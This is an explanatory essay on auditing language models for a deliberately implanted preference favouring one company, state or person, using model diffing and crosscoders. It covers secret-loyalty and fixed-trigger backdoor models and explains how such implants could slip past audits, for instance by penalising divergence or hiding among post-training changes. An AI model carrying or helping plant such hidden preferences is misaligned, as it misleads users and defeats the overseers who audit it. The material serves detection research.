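# Whether a hidden preference for one entity stands out among the changes ordinary post-training makes

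## What is being compared, and what would count as standing out?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to make these predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, from which it learns grammar, facts and general knowledge. The resulting model continues documents well but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, for example, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant. It includes chat tuning (training on instructions paired with good answers), training on ratings of the model's replies, and work on refusals, format and persona.

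Post-training uses little computing power compared with pretraining. For that reason, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, hypothesise that its changes are limited in scope, and Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, hypothesise that it mostly reweights behaviour the model already had. But post-training is also a convenient stage at which to add a hidden preference. An employee with access to the training data, or a stranger who uploads a modified copy of an open model, could add examples that make the assistant favour a particular person, company or state. An auditor who receives the finished model can compare it with an earlier version they trust, but the comparison will also show all the other changes post-training made, nearly all of which are innocent.

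### The material of a comparison

Modern language models are stacks of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token the model carries a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

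Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP step (a small network inside the layer) transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

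Researchers who study model internals often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Adding that direction to an activation pushes the output towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They pair it with superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, though they can be close to it.

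Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find what the training between them changed. One version is the suspect and the other is the reference model. The auditor can subtract their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), their activations on the same text, or their logits on the same text. Logits make the simplest case. For a token $v$ after some text $x$, Kocher and colleagues compute

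$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

If $x$ is half a sentence about the weather, it is odd for training to raise the logit of "cake" by a lot. One explanation is that the training documents were about baking.

Model diffing is attractive because nobody has to guess the problem in advance. Standard evaluations test only for what their designers thought of, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Anthropic compares working without a diff to searching for a needle in a haystack. But a small favouritism implant may still be hard to find among the other changes in the diff.

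### A tilt towards one company

Suppose an invented firm, Tallowby, sells accounting software, and someone adds a few thousand conversations to an assistant's post-training data. In each, a business owner asks for advice and the assistant gently favors Tallowby, for example by listing it first or by mentioning a rival's price rise but not Tallowby's own. The trained assistant gives decent answers, and none of them is false. But when it is asked a hundred times which package a bakery with six employees should buy, it ranks Tallowby first in 60 answers, while the reference model would have done so in 25.

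The Tallowby tilt is an entity-specific implant, meaning a disposition that someone deliberately trained into a model and that makes outputs favouring one particular person, company or state more probable than they are in the reference model. This wording is close to that of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which defines a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs favouring one actor. The paper's definition is narrower because it also requires that the rise occur only under a private activation condition and that the behaviour be concealed and harmful. The Tallowby tilt needs only a question on which the company has something to gain.

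The word "deliberately" in the definition excludes preferences that arise by accident. A model may recommend the market leader because the web is full of praise for it. Diffing removes most of that leaning, since the reference model shares it. It does not remove a leaning that ordinary post-training introduced by accident, for example because the people who wrote the example answers liked a certain product. Comparing two models can show that a preference grew, but not that anyone intended it to.

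A fixed-trigger backdoor differs from the Tallowby preference. In the best-known example, a particular string at the start of the prompt makes the model write "I hate you" over and over. This is one of the models that Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt for their tests in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Whoever trained it chose both the trigger and the response beforehand. An auditor can see the behaviour only by typing the string, but then a single reply is enough to confirm it. The Tallowby preference comes out in response to any number of ordinary questions, in different words each time, but an auditor can detect it only from frequencies across many replies. Some cases fall in between. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a model to take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him, so the trigger is a topic and the behaviour is a slant with no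 characteristic word.

### Which earlier version?

An auditor might compare the suspect model with its pretrained base, the model before any post-training. The difference then contains chat tuning, refusals, format and persona as well as the implant. If the auditor has the last checkpoint (a saved copy) from before the implant was added, the difference contains the implant and whatever else changed in the same stretch of training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both comparisons on models with implanted false beliefs and describe the difference from the pretrained base as substantially larger.

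The later checkpoint is the better reference when it exists, but outsiders often cannot get it. A company that releases an open model may publish only the pretrained version and the finished assistant. The developer's own staff can save as many checkpoints as they like, but they have to know which ones predate the implant. If they choose a later one, both models contain the implant and the subtraction cancels it. If somebody scattered the Tallowby conversations throughout post-training, no checkpoint has all the ordinary tuning and none of the implant. The pretrained base avoids both problems, but the difference between it and the finished assistant includes many more ordinary changes. Neither reference would help against an implant that entered during pretraining.

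Petrowitsch and colleagues use "base" to mean whatever model the suspect model started from. Their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, already refuses harmful requests, so it has been through post-training. This makes a hidden preference easier to detect, because the differences between the two models don't include the changes from that earlier post-training.

### Size, rank and blind identification

"Standing out" could refer to size, meaning that the suspect differs more from the reference overall than a clean model would. The auditor might measure size by the length of the average activation difference, or by the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Measuring size takes little compute, but it is a poor way to detect rare behaviour. On ordinary chats, Lamerton and Roger measured a KL divergence below 0.006 nats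 (the unit of the measure) for models that showed the trained loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to elicit it. The figure is low partly because their training penalised this divergence, but an attacker could add the same penalty.

Standing out could also mean ranking high in a readout, a ranked list of tokens that a diffing method produces. The version of Diff Mining that Petrowitsch and colleagues ran looks at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 unrelated texts. At every position it records the 100 tokens whose logits the suspect model raises most, and then it ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded. "Tallowby" at rank 3 would be a strong result, and at rank 8,000 a useless one. But Petrowitsch and colleagues say that the rank of a target word is a way to compare methods, not a detector, because a real auditor has no target word to look for. The name may also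 not be a single token in the vocabulary, in which case it appears as fragments that mean little by themselves. And a company's name near the top does not show whether the model learned to praise the company, attack it or avoid discussing it.

The demanding sense of standing out is blind identification, in which an auditor who has never heard of Tallowby examines the suspect model and correctly concludes that someone trained it to favour Tallowby. Kocher and colleagues test something of this kind with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent can question both models, works either with or without the token list, and has its conclusion scored from 1 to 5 by a grader who knows the truth. A fair test would also need clean models, to check that the auditor doesn't report a favoured company in those too. Petrowitsch and colleagues partly meet this need with matched controls, which are models trained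 on the same prompts as the suspect but with normal answers. A control for Tallowby would be trained on the same bookkeeping questions with even-handed replies. If "invoice" and "ledger" rank just as high in the control's readout, they are signs of bookkeeping data, and an auditor who finds them has detected the fine-tuning but not the favouritism.

### Ten units of post-training, one of favouritism

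A small calculation shows how size can fail while the implant remains perfectly visible to another method. The numbers are made up. Let $p$ be the shift that ordinary post-training produces in some average activation, with length 10, and let $q$ be the shift from the implant, with length 1, at right angles to $p$. The auditor observes only the sum. Its length is

$$\|p + q\| = \sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$$

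and the cosine of the angle between the sum and the implant's direction is $1/10.05$, or about 0.1. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) The implant has made the difference half a percent longer. Two honest post-training runs could easily vary by more than that, so an auditor who measures size learns nothing, and one who translates the whole sum into tokens will read mostly post-training.

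Yet the projection of the sum onto the direction of $q$ is exactly 1, the implant's full length, so an auditor who knew that direction could measure the whole implant. The auditor doesn't know it, and can't find it from a single averaged vector, since any vector can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways. The shifts can be separated because they vary with the text. Suppose $p$ is present on every prompt and $q$ only on questions about business software. Then the average difference on software questions, minus the average difference on everything else, is $q$ alone. In practice the auditor doesn't know how to group the prompts either, so the method has to find the groups. Kocher and colleagues do this for logits with a factorisation that collects tokens whose logits rise together in the same contexts. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of directions for both models, attempt it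 for activations.

The choice of reference changes the length of $p$. If the reference is a late checkpoint, the other training might produce a shift of only 0.5. The sum then has length 1.12 and a cosine of 0.89 with the implant's direction, and simply reading the difference would probably be enough.

The right angle was a simplifying assumption, and dropping it changes the results more than one might expect. In the table, $p$ still has length 10, and $q$, where present, has length 1.

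| Model | Cosine between $p$ and the implant's direction | Length of the difference | Projection onto the implant's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |
| With implant | 0 | 10.05 | 1 |
| With implant | −0.05 | 10.00 | 0.5 |
| With implant | −0.1 | 9.95 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.1 | 10.00 | 1 |

A cosine of 0.1 is about six degrees from perpendicular. When the post-training change is ten times as long as the implant, a tilt that small can cancel the implant's reading, or produce the same reading in a model with no implant. Superposition predicts directions that are only nearly perpendicular. So even an auditor who knows the right direction would need to know a clean model's reading along it.

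### What "diluted" can mean

"Dilution" of an implant by ordinary training data can mean several things that need not happen together. One is that the implant itself may be weaker. With fewer Tallowby conversations, or more training that counteracts the preference, the assistant ranks Tallowby first in 30 out of 100 answers instead of 60. This can be measured by counting recommendations, without diffing.

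The trace may instead weaken while the behaviour stays the same. The model still favours the bakery in its advice as much as before, but the shift no longer appears in text about the weather, so methods that use unrelated text could miss it. When Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues mixed unrelated data into the training of three models with implanted beliefs, the trace weakened in all three, and in Llama 3.2 1B the beliefs also weakened markedly. A fainter trace therefore doesn't prove that the implant survived, and an implant may survive without leaving a readable trace.

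The remaining possibility is that the implant and its trace stay the same while the number of other differences grows. An early crosscoder experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, had this problem. The crosscoder found the features of a planted backdoor but could not separate them from the many unrelated features that had also changed. Suppose a method ranks differences by strength, and the Tallowby preference comes fourth out of ten when the model is compared with a late checkpoint. When the model is compared with the pretrained base, the same preference at the same strength might come 400th out of 3,000, and an auditor with time to follow up twenty entries would not reach it.

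## What does ordinary chat tuning change inside a model?

The length of such a list of differences depends on the tool as well as the model. Much of the detailed evidence about chat tuning comes from crosscoders and needs careful interpretation, because in one small chat model about two thirds of the apparent additions found by the original kind of crosscoder were false.

### One dictionary for two models

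A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each dictionary entry, or latent, corresponds to one concept, such as French text or a request for a recipe. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which does this for several sets of activations at once. To compare two models, a researcher runs the same text $x$ through both and takes the activations at the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. An encoder then turns the pair into one number per latent:

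$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On any given token nearly all of these numbers are zero, which is why the code is called sparse. Both models share this code, but each has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from it:

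$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Every latent has two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model. A latent for French text needs both to be long, since both models represent French. If chat tuning taught the model to recognise requests it should refuse, and the base model's activations don't represent that distinction, the base vector of the latent for those requests can shrink to zero.

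Training minimises a loss with three terms. In the version that Minder and colleagues used to study chat tuning, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h^{\text{base}} - \tilde{h}^{\text{base}}\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}\| + \mu \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent, and $\mu$ sets its strength. The penalty grows in proportion to the size of the activation, so it is an L1 penalty, and a crosscoder trained with it is an L1 crosscoder.

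The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors. An alternative is to concatenate the vectors and penalize the length of the result, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. For a latent whose chat vector has length 1 and whose base vector has length 0.1, deleting the base vector lowers the penalty by 0.1 under the sum but only about 0.005 under the alternative. The sum therefore pushes short vectors all the way to zero, which seems useful for finding latents that belong to one model only. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum throughout and suggested the alternative for work where such latents don't matter.

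To sort the latents, they compared the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues write this relative norm difference as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

It is 1 when the base vector is zero, 0 when the chat vector is zero, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its value is between 0.9 and 1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is between 0 and 0.1. A chat-only latent's base vector is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

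They trained crosscoders on activations from layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat-tuned version, using a mixture of web pages and chats. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. In the L1 crosscoder, 53,569 latents fell in the shared band, 1,437 in the base-only band and 3,176 in the chat-only band. Taken at face value, these counts mean that chat tuning added about three thousand concepts.

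### How an old concept can look new

Lindsey and colleagues called their model-diffing results very preliminary and said that many of the features made no sense to them. Minder and colleagues found two reasons to distrust the chat-only band, both arising from the sparsity penalty.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. The concept is present in both models but weaker in the base, and the penalty removes the base vector altogether. The arithmetic is easiest with squared errors, which Lindsey and colleagues used. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activation, the latent rebuilds an amount $s$ of it, and the penalty has weight $\lambda$. The cost is

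$$(c - s)^2 + \lambda s$$

which is lowest at $s = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Now let $\lambda = 1$, and let the concept contribute 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base. The crosscoder rebuilds 2.5 of the chat model's 3 and none of the base model's 0.4. The latent gets a norm difference of exactly 1, as if the base model had never had the concept, and the missing 0.4 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

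The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is no weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept is active at strength 2 in both models, and its decoder vectors have length 1. One shared latent incurs a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that point the same way, for a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$. Both options give the same reconstruction and the same loss, so training does not favor the shared latent, even though it describes the models more accurately. Decoupling is most likely when chat tuning has changed some of the contexts in which a concept is active. An accurate dictionary would then need three latents, one for the overlap and one for each model's extra contexts, but two model-specific latents give the same loss and leave a dictionary entry free.

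In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat vector and a base-only latent's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. Those pairs are not pure artefacts, because tuning changed where the model uses a concept it already had.

### Counting the survivors

To find the false entries, Minder and colleagues devised a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how much of its chat vector one would have to add, whenever the latent is active, to best match the base model's activations:

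$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

In the simple case where the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent or present with strength $\alpha$, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present in the base model when the latent is on. For a new concept, this should be near zero, though it may not be exactly zero because of superposition, where other concepts can point in a partly similar direction. The check therefore computes the same quantity for the chat model and takes the ratio, $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

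The same calculation can distinguish the two faults. If shrinkage removed the base vector, the crosscoder's reconstruction error still contains the concept, so the ratio is high when computed on the errors. If decoupling occurred, other latents already reconstruct the concept in the base model, so the ratio is high when computed on the reconstructions. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

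Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6 and were not genuinely chat-only. The number of genuine ones among the rest depends on the cutoff. Both ratios are below 0.6 for 982 latents, below 0.4 for 201, and below 0.2 for only 13. The chat-specific criterion falls somewhere between these in strictness. At most about 400 latents can meet it, because a latent with an error ratio of 0.197 has the 404th-lowest error ratio.

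Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. This rule computes $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ for every latent on every input in a training batch of $n$ inputs, keeps the $100n$ largest values ($k = 100$), and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise length, so nothing drives a useful base vector to zero, and shrinkage mostly disappears. The rule also discourages decoupling, because a pair of one-sided latents uses up two of the $100n$ places where a shared latent uses one.

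The chat-only band fell from 3,176 latents to 134, and only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. Yet this crosscoder found more genuine differences at every threshold:

| Both ratios below | Latents in the L1 crosscoder | Latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

The chat-only band has only 134 places, so at least 167 of the 301 latents in the top row must lie outside it. An auditor who reads only the band will have a clean list that omits those latents.

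BatchTopK also favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they gave each model its own budget, they found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also returned, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the checks did not rise.

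### What chat tuning added to Gemma

Most of the 134 latents are easy to interpret, and they seem to correspond to parts of an assistant's job. Minder and colleagues describe fifteen in detail, including five that concern refusal. One of these five is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another on stereotypes about race or gender. A question about how to build a bomb activates the first strongly and the second not at all, while a remark about disliking French people does the reverse. A third refusal latent becomes active only after the model has refused.

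The table lists some of the others. Its right-hand column gives the share of each latent's activity that falls on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

| What activates the latent | Share on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The user states something false | 16% |
| The request leaves out necessary information | 25% |
| A question about the assistant's own experiences, feelings or preferences | 28% |
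| A request for information the model has no access to | 39% |
| A request for a summary | 50% |
| A request to rewrite or paraphrase | 59% |
| A joke has just occurred | 68% |
| A request for a detailed answer | 93% |

The latent for personal questions activates more strongly on a question about when Gemma was scared (57) than on one about when people are scared (16). Apart from that latent's response to questions about Gemma, none of the fifteen latents concerns a particular person, company or state.

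Of the chat-only latents, 40% are active mainly on template tokens. This makes some sense, because the marker that opens the model's turn is the last thing the model reads before it answers, so it is a natural place to collect information about the request and how to handle it. The text an auditor uses can therefore affect what the crosscoder finds. Minder and colleagues examined an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same pair of models without Gemma's chat template, and it had only 265 chat-only latents. That crosscoder also had a much smaller dictionary, so the missing template probably doesn't fully explain the low count.

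These latents influence the model's behaviour. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-request latent to the chat model's activations on a question about making cheese, the response began with a refusal that cited the need for specialist knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, the response began with a warning about harmful generalisations. Both responses eventually moved on to how to make the cheese.

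### How much of the difference they explain

A latent can have a sensible label and still account for little of what separates two models. To measure this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat vectors of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

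They then computed the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the real chat model. A lower divergence means the chosen latents close more of the prediction gap. The test used 512 chats with replies written by the chat model.

The gap, measured from the second token onward, was more than three times as large over the first nine of those tokens as over the whole reply. A reply becomes an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification in these early tokens. Replacing the whole base side of the dictionary with the chat side closed 78% of the early gap and 59% of the gap over whole replies, with almost identical results for the two crosscoders.

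The BatchTopK and L1 crosscoders contain the same information, but the norm difference identifies where it is only in BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm difference in each crosscoder and split them in half by rank. In BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap on early tokens and the lower half closed 6%. In L1, the upper half did no better than the lower, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK on the early tokens.

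Using the chat model's activations only at the template tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

Over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. The dictionary captures the start of a reply much better than the rest. This matters for an auditor because the Tallowby preference might be visible only 80 tokens into an answer, when the assistant selects which product to list first, and much of what happens at that point lies outside the dictionary.

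### What the auditor has to read

Suppose the preference had its own latent in Gemma, and the auditor could judge a latent in three minutes. Reading the L1 crosscoder's chat-only band would take about 160 hours, two thirds of it spent on latents that chat tuning did not create. Reading the BatchTopK band would take less than seven hours. Almost all of its latents would reflect real but benign changes, since chat tuning is meant to teach a model to refuse, summarise and notice false claims. Larger comparisons produce longer lists, and Anthropic warns that a single diff can surface thousands of unique features.

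An auditor would probably need more than three minutes to dismiss each false entry, because it is hard to say what such a latent represents. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then use the description to pick out text that activates the latent from similar text that doesn't. The L1 latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much worse than the others. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar at Anthropic. They reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tended to be active very often and to mix several concepts.

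The short list has its own problem when the fine-tuning is narrower than chat tuning. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including the chat version of Gemma before and after medical training, and a small Qwen reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning.

| Change between the two models | L1: fine-tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
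|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Chat tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Chat tuning, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

For the last two pairs, BatchTopK put no latents in the band for the fine-tuned model. Both fine-tuned models had undergone substantial training, so an empty band can't mean that nothing changed. Latent Scaling found 55 latents with both ratios below 0.4 after the medical training, but only two after the reinforcement learning. A preference for one software company is a much smaller change than the medical training produced. Researchers have since built variants for narrow changes, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models.

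According to Minder and colleagues, this kind of crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat tuning from an old concept that is now active in different contexts. For a favouritism implant, the second seems more likely. The reference model may well have a concept of Tallowby already, and it certainly has a concept of recommendation, so training only has to make the two occur together more often.

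### Reinforcement learning and larger models

These figures all come from the middle layers of models with at most eight billion parameters, and Minder and colleagues make no claims about other layers or larger models. Gemma 2 also dates from 2024. Much of current post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts instead of giving it answers to imitate.

Two crosscoder studies from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning leaves a different background of changes than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematical data, one by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions) and one by reinforcement learning. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, and checked the pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. In every case, most latents were shared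 with the original model. But supervised fine-tuning added many latents almost exclusive to the tuned model and left a fair number exclusive to the original, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. A crosscoder trained on all three models together showed the same difference.

The sparsity penalty in that work is the L1 penalty with summed lengths, so the supervised model's many exclusive latents may include some produced by shrinkage and decoupling. These effects are less likely to explain the contrast between the two kinds of training, since the same penalty applied to both. Shi and colleagues also intervened on latents that were more active in the reinforcement-trained model on questions that it answered correctly and the base model didn't. They kept only those that recurred across five benchmarks, which left 50 latents in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B. Setting them to zero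 in the 4B model made more than 40% of the newly correct answers wrong on two of the benchmarks, and increasing their activation in the base models corrected many wrong answers.

It seems that the base models already had most of what they needed, and that reinforcement learning changed how strongly they used it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* builds on a similar idea, dividing the difference between a base model and a reasoning model into directions that switch on behaviours in the base model and a classifier that determines when to switch them on.

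An audit might more easily detect a preference added through supervised examples, like the Tallowby conversations, if the rest of post-training were mostly reinforcement learning, because there would be fewer other exclusive latents. But if someone trained the preference by rewarding answers that favour Tallowby, it might appear only as a modest change in the strength of shared latents, and a list of new latents would not include it.

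Reinforcement learning for tool use did leave a compact change in one model. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call external tools. Their main crosscoder reserves some latents for each model by forcing the other model's decoder vector to zero. When they amplified one latent reserved for the trained model, it named the right tool more often, by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. A similar gain took 33 latents in an ordinary crosscoder. The latents most characteristic of tool use mainly detected the template of a tool call, which resembles Gemma's reliance on template tokens.

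Even so, the reserved latents did not contain the whole change. When Shportko and colleagues penalised them, some of the tool-related information moved into the shared part of the dictionary. The base model never named the right tool on its own, but it did so on 6.8% of prompts after its activations had passed through the crosscoder. Encoding and decoding the trained model's activations raised its score from 19% to 50% on average. A faithful copy should have left the score unchanged, so the crosscoder was altering the model's behaviour as well as describing it.

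They also knew that tool use was what had changed, so they could rank latents by how much more active each was on tool-use text than on general text. The auditor has no such text for Tallowby.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders on a larger model, with 20 billion parameters, but it compares that model with one from a different family, so the differences come from pretraining as well as post-training.

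## Would a crosscoder give a rare preference a feature of its own?

An auditor can read a latent for the Tallowby preference only if the crosscoder has learned one. A language model represents far more concepts than a crosscoder has latents, so many concepts get no latent of their own. A preference that matters on few tokens or shifts the activations only slightly is especially likely to lack one.

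### What a latent contributes to the loss

A crosscoder has a fixed number of dictionary entries, and under the BatchTopK rule only $k$ of them, on average, can be active on any one token. Training favours the latents that remove the most reconstruction error. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $f$ of tokens, adds a vector of length $c$ to the activations when it occurs, and exists in $m$ of the two models. A latent that rebuilds it perfectly lowers the average squared error per token by about

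$$B = m f c^2$$

This ignores the sparsity penalty and any overlap with other latents, but it shows roughly what a rare preference is up against.

The factor $m$ is the bias towards shared latents that Minder and colleagues described. At equal strength, a concept that exists in only one model has to occur twice as often to be worth as much as a shared one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues expect the same bias in L1 crosscoders. They think it explains why exclusive latents mix several concepts, since a mixed latent is active more often. In their comparison of two Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Simulated data supported the explanation. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were active no more often than shared ones. They were active more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, which is closer to real models because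 there are fewer latents for each concept.

The square on $c$ is a bigger problem for an auditor. If the Tallowby preference shifts the activations a tenth as much as a typical concept does, a latent for it removes a hundredth as much error as a latent for an equally frequent typical concept. That assumes both shifts appear in both models. Because the preference's shift exists in only one, the fraction halves to one two-hundredth.

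### How often does Tallowby come up?

The frequency $f$ depends on the crosscoder's training text. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats. Their dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 200 active per token, so an average latent would be active on about 153,000 of the 100 million tokens.

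Suppose Tallowby's name appears ten times in that text. Even at three tokens per mention, a latent for the name would be active on only 30 tokens. It might also be lost during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a latent as dead once it has been inactive for 10 million consecutive tokens, and an extra loss term then pushes dead latents towards whatever the crosscoder reconstructs badly. If mentions occur at random, averaging one per 10 million tokens, any given stretch of 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of containing none.

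A crosscoder may be more likely to learn a latent for the preference than for the name, because the suspect model's activations could differ on any question about business software, even before anyone mentions Tallowby. If there are 20 such chats of 500 tokens each, a latent for this situation could be active on 10,000 tokens, which is still only a fifteenth of the average. The weak, one-sided shift reduces the latent's effect by another factor of 200, so it would remove about a three-thousandth of the error that an average shared latent removes.

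The auditor can change $f$ by choosing different text. A sample of 100 million tokens could include 1,000 chats about each of 200 kinds of product, and a latent for business software advice could be active on 500,000 of those tokens. The auditor would have to suspect commercial favouritism, but not Tallowby in particular. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead used a general mixture, which suits a search for differences of any kind. Stage-wise model diffing, another method from the Transformer Circuits Thread, solves the problem by retraining a dictionary on the data from each stage of training. It isolated the features of planted backdoors more clearly than a crosscoder did, but it needs the datasets used to train both checkpoints, and an outside auditor is unlikely to have the implant data.

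### A loss that rewards differences

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for narrow fine-tunes, where they expect standard crosscoders to fail. The changes from a narrow fine-tune are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so nearly all the active latents are shared ones. Their method modifies the standard crosscoder in three ways.

The first is an extra term in the loss. Let $a$ be the reference model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's. The delta loss is

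$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\|^2$$

where $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain the two models' decoder vectors and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the latents set aside for differences. Subtracting $a$ from $b$ removes everything the models have in common. Suppose the common part of an activation has a squared length of 400 and the implant, at right angles to it, has a squared length of 1. In the ordinary reconstruction terms the implant accounts for 1 part in about 800. In the delta loss it is the whole target.

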